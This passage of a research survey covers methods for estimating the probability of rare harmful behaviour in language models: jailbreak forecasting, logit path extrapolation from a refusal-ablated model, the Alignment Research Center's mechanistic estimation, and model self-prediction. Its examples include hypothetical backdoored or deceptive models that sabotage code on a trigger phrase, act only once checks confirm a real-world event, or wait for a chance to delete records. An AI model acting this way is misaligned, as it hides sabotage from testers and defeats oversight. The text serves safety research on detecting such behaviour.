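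One weakness of the misuse tests is that a model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for the key word anywhere in the answer. The forecast predicted 75 percent of the cases where a later query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but no evaluation query did. Because 500 answers are too few to measure an elicitation probability much below one in 500, this experiment mainly concerns fairly effective jailbreaks that are rare among queries.

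Better estimates for individual queries could improve these forecasts. Angell and colleagues fed their importance-sampling estimates into an extreme-value model and report that it accurately predicted both the average and the worst-case harm on unseen queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes estimating the elicitation probabilities with a separate method, then using the forecast to extend them to deployment scale.

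Jones and colleagues checked no forecasts beyond three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That may be true if the line stays straight, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends it by six orders of magnitude.

### When the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 toxic prompts that real users had written, taken from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 prompts. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

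These figures make the method look worse than it would in ordinary use, because they take the worst deployment size for each model and come from evaluation sets less than half as large as the smallest used by Jones and colleagues. But they show that the method's reassuring tendency to overestimate does not hold for every kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is somewhat too high on average because of randomness in the top ten scores and the usual way of fitting the line. If the tail is heavier than the fitted line, the forecast will be too low, and if it is lighter, too high. Forecasts can also be too high when scores approach a ceiling. On ordinary WildChat prompts, forecasts of a toxicity classifier's highest scores were too high on average, apparently because the scores flattened out while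 the line kept rising.

More data does not always fix this. In one set of tests on a small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest offensive-word score among ten times as many prompts as they had measured. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 measured prompts and too high with 25,000.

A worse problem arises when deployment contains a kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. In one constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3 percent of the prompts carried text optimised to break its defences. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample had none, the line was fitted only to ordinary prompts, and the forecast was far too low.

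If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict the rare behaviour well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They fine-tune it on many simulated evaluations and deployments to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. A gentler version, which barely changed the model, reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. Their first attempts on those prompts had ruined the models, which mostly answered with strings of asterisks. They tested only kinds of input that had appeared in training, so there is little reason yet to expect the method to work for a kind that nobody anticipated.

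### Extrapolating between two models

Testers cannot use a trend across queries to estimate how often a model will fail on one particular prompt if its failures there are too rare to sample. Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, instead finds a trend for that prompt by gradually turning a misbehaving model into the model under test.

A language model's token probabilities come from scores called logits. The method runs the original model alongside a less safe version and mixes their logits:

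mixed logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (unsafe logits).

The mixed model gives each token a probability proportional to p^α · q^(1−α), where p is the token's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the unsafe one. It matches the original model at α = 1 and the unsafe model at α = 0. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a related technique that exaggerates the difference between two models to make rare behaviours easier to find, but it does not estimate how often they occur.

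The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and moves towards the unsafe one in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, and stops when none are harmful. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the harmful share and extends the line to α = 1.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 percent of answers are harmful at α = 0.6 and 4 percent at α = 0.7. The share falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so the estimate for the original model is 4 in 100,000. But a tester who samples 100 answers at α = 0.7 would expect only four harmful ones, and would see two or fewer about a quarter of the time. If the tester sees two, the same calculation gives 2.5 in a million, which is 16 times lower. Fitting more than two mixtures reduces this error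 but does not remove it.

The test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and an unsafe version made by removing the model's refusal direction. From 200 harmful requests, the test kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. Each method then had to distinguish requests with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts from those with none. A method's score was the chance that it would give a higher estimate to a random request from the first group than to one from the second. Logit path extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling.

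This result helps find the riskier prompts, but it does not show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The comparison with importance sampling is also less informative than it seems, because the proposal was the unsafe model alone, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep a proposal close to the original model.

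A commenter objected that the unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe model says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Mixing in the unsafe model makes "numbskull" much more common but leaves "buffoon" about as rare as before. All the insults the tester observes will be "numbskull", and the line will give an estimate of about one in a million, although the true probability of an insult is 11 in a million.

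This is the same problem as under-coverage in importance sampling, but here it affects the shape of the trend. If the unsafe model says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" once in 100,000, "buffoon" becomes the more common insult only above about α = 0.82, where insults of either kind are far too rare to appear in 100 answers. More generally, if each form of a failure follows its own straight line, the logarithm of their total curves upwards towards the original model, so a line fitted where failures are common will give an estimate that is too low.

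The commenter proposed a different way of mixing that limits how much the unsafe model can raise any token's probability. With a limit of 2, no token can become more than twice as likely as in the original model, and the excess goes to other tokens. In the example, "numbskull" could rise to at most 2 in a million and "buffoon" to 2 in 100,000. Someone could then train the unsafe model to cause as many failures as possible within the limit, and raising "buffoon" would add the most.

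The limit also guarantees that, over an answer of T tokens, no event becomes more than 2^T times as likely as in the original model. This gives a lower bound on the original model's failure rate, but a safety case needs an upper bound. For 100 tokens the factor is about 10³⁰, so even the lower bound is practically useless unless the limit is much tighter at most tokens. The developers replied that the idea seemed better suited to building proposal distributions for importance sampling. The commenter thought it might help with extrapolation as well, but was unsure whether the failure rate would still follow a straight line.

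### Failures that are not on the trend

Both methods assume that unobserved failures follow the same trend as observed ones. The forecast across queries therefore assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers adapt to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum measured only the mildest prompts in the password game and used them to forecast the results of the others, the squared error rose from about 3 to about 14.

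A deliberate trigger would break the assumption. Suppose a model sabotages code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Its elicitation probability could be one in a billion on every ordinary query and close to 1 on queries with the phrase, with nothing in between. The highest scores among a million ordinary queries would then form a smooth tail that looks harmless. Mixing in a model that refuses less often would probably not help, because it would increase compliance with harmful requests but would not add the phrase to the prompt.

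## Estimating from a model's internals without finding an example

A model that sabotages code only when its input contains a certain phrase needs some mechanism in its weights for recognising that phrase. The Alignment Research Center argues that researchers could find this mechanism by analysing the network and estimate how often it would activate, even if no tester guesses the phrase. The Center calls such estimates mechanistic.

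### Inputs that nobody can find

Hilton's model that misbehaves only in 2032 would be hard to catch by testing. As he explains in *Low Probability Estimation*, testers would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because an intelligent model could notice other details that do not fit. But someone who could read the network might see a branch that depends on the year, and could then remove it.

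Cryptography provides cases where searching for the input is practically hopeless. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a chosen string to a text that produces it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt starts with 100 zeros. Each bit of a good hash behaves like a coin flip, so the probability for a random prompt is

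2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the probability in one line, but finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Improving a prompt step by step does not help, because changing one letter scrambles the whole hash. The model's outputs don't help either, since a prompt whose hash starts with 99 zeros gets the same harmless answer as one whose hash starts with none.

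A good estimator would also make the tester's job easier, because the tester would only need a distribution that contains the trigger somewhere, not the trigger itself. For the 2032 model, Hilton suggests leaving blanks in the fake documents for details such as the president's name, then filling them at random. The model will classify most of the results as fake, but it may classify a few as real. The estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail and together cause the bad behaviour. It could then estimate how likely all three are to fire at once, even if nobody knows which names and details would make them fire.

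The Center's own example involves 20 features, which are patterns in a network's activations that stand for something. Suppose the catastrophe detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 different respects at once, and the analyst finds a feature in the model that causes each one. If each feature is active one time in 100, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

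(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Suppose an event occurs only when 20 features are all present, and each feature is present in about 1 percent of runs. If the features are independent, the event is too rare to find by sampling in practice, but 10,000 ordinary runs would show each feature about 100 times. Multiplying the 20 measured frequencies would then estimate the event's probability with a relative error of a little under 50 percent.

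Splitting also multiplies probabilities, but it measures each stage in runs that have passed the earlier stages. Here, nobody observes the 20 features together, so the result depends on the assumption that they are independent. If they always appeared together, the true probability would be one in 100, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

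The presumption of independence is the rule of treating two quantities as independent until one finds a reason not to. Mathematicians often reason this way about questions they cannot settle. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), but mathematicians expect it, partly because there would be infinitely many if a number being prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper from the Center, sets out a general theory of such arguments.

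A small logic puzzle from the Alignment Research Center shows how the presumption works and how to correct it. Five variables are each true or false with equal probability, and three conditions must all hold:

- x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true
- x₂ is false, or x₃ is true, or x₅ is false
- x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true

Each condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it holds with probability 7/8. If we assume the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability (7/8)³, or about 67 percent. The true answer is 20 of the 32 possible settings, or 62.5 percent. The estimate is slightly too high because no two of these conditions can fail together. For instance, the first fails only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. Once we notice this, we can add the three failure probabilities to get 3/8, then subtract that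 from 1 to get the exact answer.

With thousands of variables and conditions, nobody can count the settings, but we may still notice patterns. If most conditions require variables to be true, settings with many true variables will tend to satisfy many conditions at once, so assuming the conditions are independent will give an estimate that is too low. The Center corrects for this by estimating the probability separately for each possible number of true variables, then averaging the results. It still assumes independence within each group.

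These estimates are best guesses, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a network cannot misbehave on some set of inputs. Such proofs usually have to allow for the worst case at every layer, so the range of outputs they cannot rule out tends to widen until it includes almost anything. A best guess can assume that errors partly cancel, which is why the Center hopes this approach can work on much larger networks, but nothing guarantees that the guess is close. The Center acknowledges that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is computationally intractable in general, and aims only for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour.

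### Passing a bell curve through the network

The Center proposed applying the presumption to a neural network by modelling its activations one layer at a time. The method treats the model and the catastrophe detector as a single network. It starts with a description of the inputs, estimates the distribution of activations they would cause in the next layer, and continues in this way until it reaches the output.

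In the simplest useful version, the description of each layer is a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. A mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair of neurons are enough to specify it. The covariance measures how far two neurons tend to rise and fall together. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the inputs.
2. At a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, replace the mean with Wμ and the covariance with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
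3. At an activation function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is no longer Gaussian. Calculate its mean and covariance, and continue with the Gaussian that has the same ones.
4. At the end, read off the probability that the final number exceeds the detector's threshold t. If this number has mean m and standard deviation s, the estimate is 1 − Φ((t − m)/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

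The approximation happens in the third step. Matching the mean and covariance gives the Gaussian closest to the true distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but discards everything else about the distribution's shape.

Even a tiny network shows this drawback. It takes two inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, applies a ReLU to each, and adds the results. The detector fires if the sum exceeds 5. After the ReLU, each value has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. The table gives the estimates for two independent inputs and for two inputs that are always equal.

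| Inputs | Mean of sum | Standard deviation | Gaussian estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.8 in 10 million | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Always equal | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 1,000 |

When the inputs are equal, the method accounts for their covariance and gives an estimate almost a thousand times higher. But both estimates are much too low, the first by a factor of over 1,000, because the sum has a longer upper tail than a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. The ReLU causes this by cutting off the negative side and leaving the positive side unchanged.

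Two neurons are an unfavourable case, because a sum of many weakly related numbers is usually closer to a Gaussian. However, the fit generally improves last in the tail, which is the part that matters here. Hilton mentions that the Center's researchers found the same problem in small language models, where a Gaussian fitted the bulk of the final-layer values but did not describe the tails well.

The Gaussian version could also support a new kind of adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for single inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Here, they could instead adjust the mean and covariance of the input distribution to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower it. Each round would cover a distribution of inputs, including many that nobody has tried.

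The Alignment Research Center also suggested replacing the Gaussian with a set of features that switch on independently. Interpretability researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few patterns. But if the training data contains no catastrophes, the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter for them. The Center's variant calculates each layer's features from those of the layer before, without data, so in principle it can take account of events too rare to sample. However, its training objective still strongly favours describing typical behaviour, so it could leave out a feature for lethality, which might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary activations. The Center described the choice of a better training objective as a major open question.

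### Two ways in which the method fails

The Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed and gives two counterexamples. In one, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), which is 1 for half of all inputs and looks random to any simple analysis. The first layer passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again from x, compares the two values, and outputs 1 if they match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100 percent.

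The method estimates 50 percent. After the first layer, it has a description of x and a description of h(x), but h is too complicated for it to represent how x determines h(x), so it treats the two as independent. The comparison at the second layer then looks like one between two separate coin flips. If a network made 30 such comparisons with 30 different functions and acted only when all of them matched, the method would estimate a probability of about one in a billion for something that happens every time.

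The general problem is that the method discards information about how the network computed each number, so it misses correlations between layers that do related computations. The Center proposes recognising that both layers compute h(x), treating it as a single coin flip, and using the same result in both places. This would require modelling all the layers together. A commenter on the post doubted that this was feasible, since tracking correlations between every pair of layers could already take about as much compute as training the model, and the catastrophe detector may be far larger than the model it checks.

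The other counterexample concerns modelling all the activations together. In a real run, the activations are always consistent, meaning that some input produces all of them. A probability distribution over activations can either include inconsistent combinations or exclude them, and both choices cause problems.

If the distribution includes combinations of internal values that no real input produces, the estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own calculations. Suppose the network calculates some quantity in two ways and does something drastic if the answers differ. The answers never differ on a real input, but the distribution may give some probability to combinations in which they do, and the estimate would then count catastrophes that cannot happen.

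If the distribution excludes inconsistent combinations, every combination it includes comes from some real input. The estimate is then the exact probability of catastrophe for some distribution of inputs, so it can be above zero only if that distribution includes a catastrophic input. In effect, the method has to find an example, which it was supposed to avoid.

The Center illustrates this with a function that has N possible inputs. There is a 50 percent chance that it returns 0 for all of them and a 50 percent chance that it returns 1 for exactly one, and no feasible computation can tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability that a random input returns 1 is

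½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

For a million inputs, that is one in two million. A method that allows only consistent activations cannot give this answer and will normally report zero, because it has no way to find the special input if there is one.

The Center concludes that an estimator should probably not use a full probability distribution over activations. It could instead track summary quantities, such as means and covariances, and calculate the estimate from them. These quantities might contradict each other in a way nobody has noticed, just as a person can reasonably assign odds to each answer to an unsolved mathematical question even though one of those answers is impossible.

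### Many checks with one cause

A further objection came up in the discussion of the Center's post. Suppose a model would misbehave once somebody factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. To avoid being fooled, the model runs several different checks before it acts. If the number really has been factored, all the checks pass together, because they have the same cause. An estimator that assumes the checks are independent will multiply their probabilities and get a probability of misbehaviour that is far too small.

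The error grows exponentially with the number of checks. If the news appears in one input in 100, and every check passes on those inputs and no others, the true probability of misbehaviour is one in 100 however many checks there are. But under the presumption of independence, each additional check makes the estimate 100 times smaller. With 20 checks, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰, the same as in the example of the 20 features.

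The commenter expected this to be fairly common, since networks often infer one fact from many pieces of evidence. Hilton's three neurons are an example. Independence may be a good assumption if someone fills the blanks in the fake documents separately and at random, but in real documents from 2032, the president's name and all the other details would be correct at once because the year really would be 2032.

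The presumption can also make estimates too high. The commenter's example is a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but will never give real ones. An estimator that does not distinguish between the two may estimate that the model sometimes gives real instructions.

The Center's researchers replied that the estimator does not have to find every correlation. Training selected some of the correlations in the network because they improved its performance, and the rest are more or less accidental. The researchers hope to keep track of the selected ones and treat the others as random, using an amount of computation comparable to that of training. They agreed that it was not very likely that everything would work out as hoped. The commenter accepted that the objection does not prove the task impossible, because training, itself a purely mechanical process,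 produced the model's understanding.

This problem seems more serious than the error in the Gaussian tail, because it leads to underestimates in the cases the Center most wants to catch. Moderate errors might not matter for telling deceptive models from benign ones, but an error of 38 orders of magnitude could easily make a deceptive model look benign. The estimator has to find the common cause, and multiplying frequencies alone doesn't reveal that one exists.

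### The matching sampling principle

Even a very crude estimate can be mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of estimating, before any analysis, that a model choosing between ten numbers will be right 10 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need a standard for how good a mechanistic estimate should be, and since 2025 the Center has compared its estimates with those from random sampling.

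The matching sampling principle, which Hilton describes as a bold conjecture, holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a mathematical quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it at least as well. The algorithm may need advice that points out structure in the network. The strongest versions of the conjecture also require the algorithm to do at least as well as importance sampling.

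Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, give a more formal version. Let M be the output of the network on a random input. If we run the network N times and take the average, the expected squared error is Var(M)/N. The mechanistic estimator G receives the weights θ and some advice π, which can be about as long as the weights. In roughly the time it takes to run the network N times, it must achieve

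(G(θ, π) − E[M])² ≤ Var(M)/N.

This is too easy as stated, because the advice could contain the answer. The researchers therefore give the network an additional input, called the context, and require the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The advice is too short to list an answer for every context, so it has to describe how the network works.

Even then, matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability p, Var(M) is about p, so the sampler's expected squared error is about p/N. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N, so it trivially meets the standard in the range where testers most need help.

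The Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. For example, suppose a detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. An estimator that uses this independence needs about 3 million runs to arrive at 10⁻¹⁸, while sampling would need about 10¹⁸. This is a good reason to look for structure, but the principle does not imply that trained networks contain enough structure of this kind.

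The main argument for the principle is that if sampling gives a surprising result, there should be a reason for it. Neyman and colleagues imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that a simple analysis predicts will output 1 half the time, but that does so only 49 percent of the time. A sampler could detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes them correlated. Given advice about this, the estimator could correct for it. Another possibility is that only ten of the bits affect the output, and by chance 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Given advice about which ten bits matter, the estimator could check every combination.

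"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Center's researchers say they usually agree on what counts. The rule is that an estimator may not assume that unexamined cases resemble the ones it has examined. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a network with a 20-bit input outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tests. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had found a reason for the results that also applied to other inputs.

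This would be a strange way to reason about an ordinary network, and the answer could be very wrong. The rule makes more sense if the network may be deceptive, since a deceptive network would behave well on every input in a test. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, extends the rule to parts of the network. An estimator is not allowed to infer that two neurons are correlated from their correlation in 100 samples. This is stricter than the Center's 2024 suggestion to measure the frequencies of features by experiment and combine them with the presumption of independence.

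The rule does not apply to facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask for homework help. The estimator has to learn these from data because no analysis of a network's weights could show them. The same account argues that this is acceptable because, although training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, nothing has shaped the world's data to do so.

### Where the advice would come from

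The principle is only that good advice exists. Hilton acknowledges that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted, unless someone points it out. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not help.

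Neyman and colleagues at the Center propose an "explaining" algorithm that tracks every step of training and builds up the advice as the network's structure develops. They conjecture that it would need at most about as much computing as the training itself. They think doubling the computing would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

An outside tester who receives only the finished weights may therefore be unable to use the Center's approach, even with unlimited access to the activations. A developer who keeps a full record of training would be in a better position, but only if someone works out how to turn that record into useful advice. The Alignment Research Center researcher says that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

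### How the programme has changed since 2024

The Center's goals have become narrower and easier to test. It first became known for work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report things it knows but does not express in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes that idea as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments. In an older summary, the Center described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks work inside, with formal verification. The 2024 post on tail risk set a more definite goal, which was to estimate a probability that can be checked. But it reported that the Center's methods had not yet done better than importance sampling in experiments.

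Since then, the Center has largely moved from language models to networks with random weights. These have little structure to find, so a mechanistic method might work without any advice. In the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares estimating a random network's behaviour to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so if researchers can make that first estimate and update it after each training step, they will have an estimate for the trained network. He expects the updating to be much harder than the first estimate.

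The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices and activation functions. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use cumulant propagation, which extends the Gaussian method. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are covariances. Higher-order cumulants, which are all zero for a Gaussian, describe departures from that shape, such as the long upper tail in the example with two ReLUs.

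The researchers choose a maximum order K and calculate the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, up to that order. Weight matrices are again easy to handle, while activation functions require an approximation. For example, if two neurons Zᵢ and Zⱼ have a joint Gaussian distribution, their covariance after an activation function φ is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) · aₖ · bₖ · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

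where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficients aₖ and bₖ depend on φ and on the mean and variance of each neuron. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. At a width of 256 this is 1/16, so its powers fall quickly to 1/256 and 1/4,096, and the first few terms give a good approximation.

This does not work when i and j are the same neuron, because a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers therefore calculate terms that repeat a neuron separately, using powers of the activation function. Without these corrections, the error would not fall with width.

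For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and an average over random weights. Experiments with ReLU networks, including some on rare events, broadly agree with the result when the network is wide and not too deep.

The method still goes through the network layer by layer, so it would fail on a network that computed the same pseudorandom bit twice. A random MLP is extremely unlikely to do this by chance. Neyman and colleagues expect recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder, because interesting structure is more likely to arise in them even when the weights are random. In trained networks, particular high-order cumulants may become important, and an estimator that keeps only the low orders would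 miss them. The Center hopes that an estimator could use advice to choose which ones to keep.

Work on random networks is also unfinished. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that current methods break down as networks get deeper, and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. Contestants try to improve estimates of the average output of random MLPs, starting with a width of 256 and eight hidden layers, and prizes in the later rounds total at least $100,000. They may use any method, including sampling, though the Center strongly expects mechanistic ones to do best.

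*Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the Center's executive director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so that if training can produce a behaviour, a similar process can explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

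## Asking the model, or reading its belief from its activations

A model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave may already have an estimate of how likely that opportunity is. A tester who could obtain this estimate would not need to run the model a billion times or work out how its weights produce each output. Asking takes a single prompt, and a small classifier that reads the activations adds almost no computation to a run. Neither method needs more computation when the behaviour is rarer, since a model can write "one in a billion" as easily as "one in ten". The model may also have better information than its testers, because its training data contained far more text about users, tools and testing than any person could read.

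Much depends on which number the tester gets. Consider an AI agent that maintains a company's database:

- Its confidence in an answer might be 90 percent that a repair script will work.
- Its prediction of its own behaviour might be one in 10,000 that it will delete records without asking.
- Its credence as a planner, if it plans sabotage, might be one in 500 that it will ever control the only backup.

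A self-prediction is already an estimate of rare behaviour. A planner's credence becomes one after a multiplication:

Pr[sabotage] = Pr[opportunity] × Pr[sabotage, given the opportunity].

If the agent is certain to act when it can, the second factor is 1 and the agent's credence is the estimate, provided that the agent judges the world correctly. Most experiments measure confidence in an answer because it is easy to check against an answer key, but that confidence has no direct bearing on the credence or the second factor.

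### Confidence in an answer

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Later training seems to have made calibration worse. Mei, Zhang and colleagues note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026) that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, does not reward accurate probabilities.

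Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. To calculate expected calibration error, the researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90 percent confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, that group has a gap of 0.2.

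The models were usually overconfident, and often gave a confidence above 85 percent for wrong answers. Their calibration looked good on easy benchmarks and poor on hard ones, as one would expect if they state high confidence whatever the question. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the benchmarks was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated of the four models.

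The effect of longer reasoning on calibration depended on whether it helped the model find the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percent and lowered the calibration error by 5.5 percent. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy hardly improved and the calibration error grew considerably, as the extra reasoning mostly made the models more confident in their wrong answers. Calibration improved on average, so the claim in the paper's abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident applies mainly to questions where reasoning doesn't help.

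Giving a model's reasoning to a fresh session and asking it to find flaws sometimes reduced the overconfidence. In one example, a model was 75 percent confident that an artist had received a commission in 1961, when the right answer was 1969. After the review, the confidence fell to 20 percent. The review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude's worse.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a clearer benefit from reasoning. They put 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. They scored its stated confidence by the chance that a random correct answer would get a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. The score improved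 even on factual questions where accuracy stayed flat.

This conflicts less with Mei and colleagues' result on SimpleQA than it seems to. Podolak and Verma's score depends only on the order of the confidences, and their model still gave wrong answers an average confidence of about 80 percent. They also used no reasoning as their baseline, while Mei and colleagues compared low with high reasoning effort.

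More important for rare behaviour, Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no stored credence to read out, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it came up with while thinking. As evidence, they found that a separate model could reconstruct very similar confidences from the chain of thought alone. They also found that sampling ten short answers and measuring how much they disagreed worked about as well as the longest reasoning.

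If they are right, asking a model for its confidence is a kind of naive sampling with a very small sample. A model that considers a dozen alternatives will almost never come across one with a probability of one in a million, so it has no basis for telling one in a million from one in a billion. However, their evidence comes from a single model and concerns confidence in answers. A model that had worked out the odds of some event could presumably report them without sampling.

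### Predicting its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can predict themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information about itself that its visible behaviour did not contain. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the work, reports that the first model still predicted itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones. In the post's discussion, one of the researchers added that models predict themselves poorly without the fine-tuning.

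Other researchers dispute how much of this is self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so they compared those probabilities with the model's stated judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the judgements tracked the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a probability by asking, because the model does compute the relevant probabilities in this case.

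Models do better at describing tendencies recently trained into them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models could then state that the code they wrote was insecure, although nothing in the training had described it as insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced the same kind of self-description with a very small change to a model's weights. They also found that this self-description was specific to each task, so a model that accurately describes one tendency may be unable to describe another.

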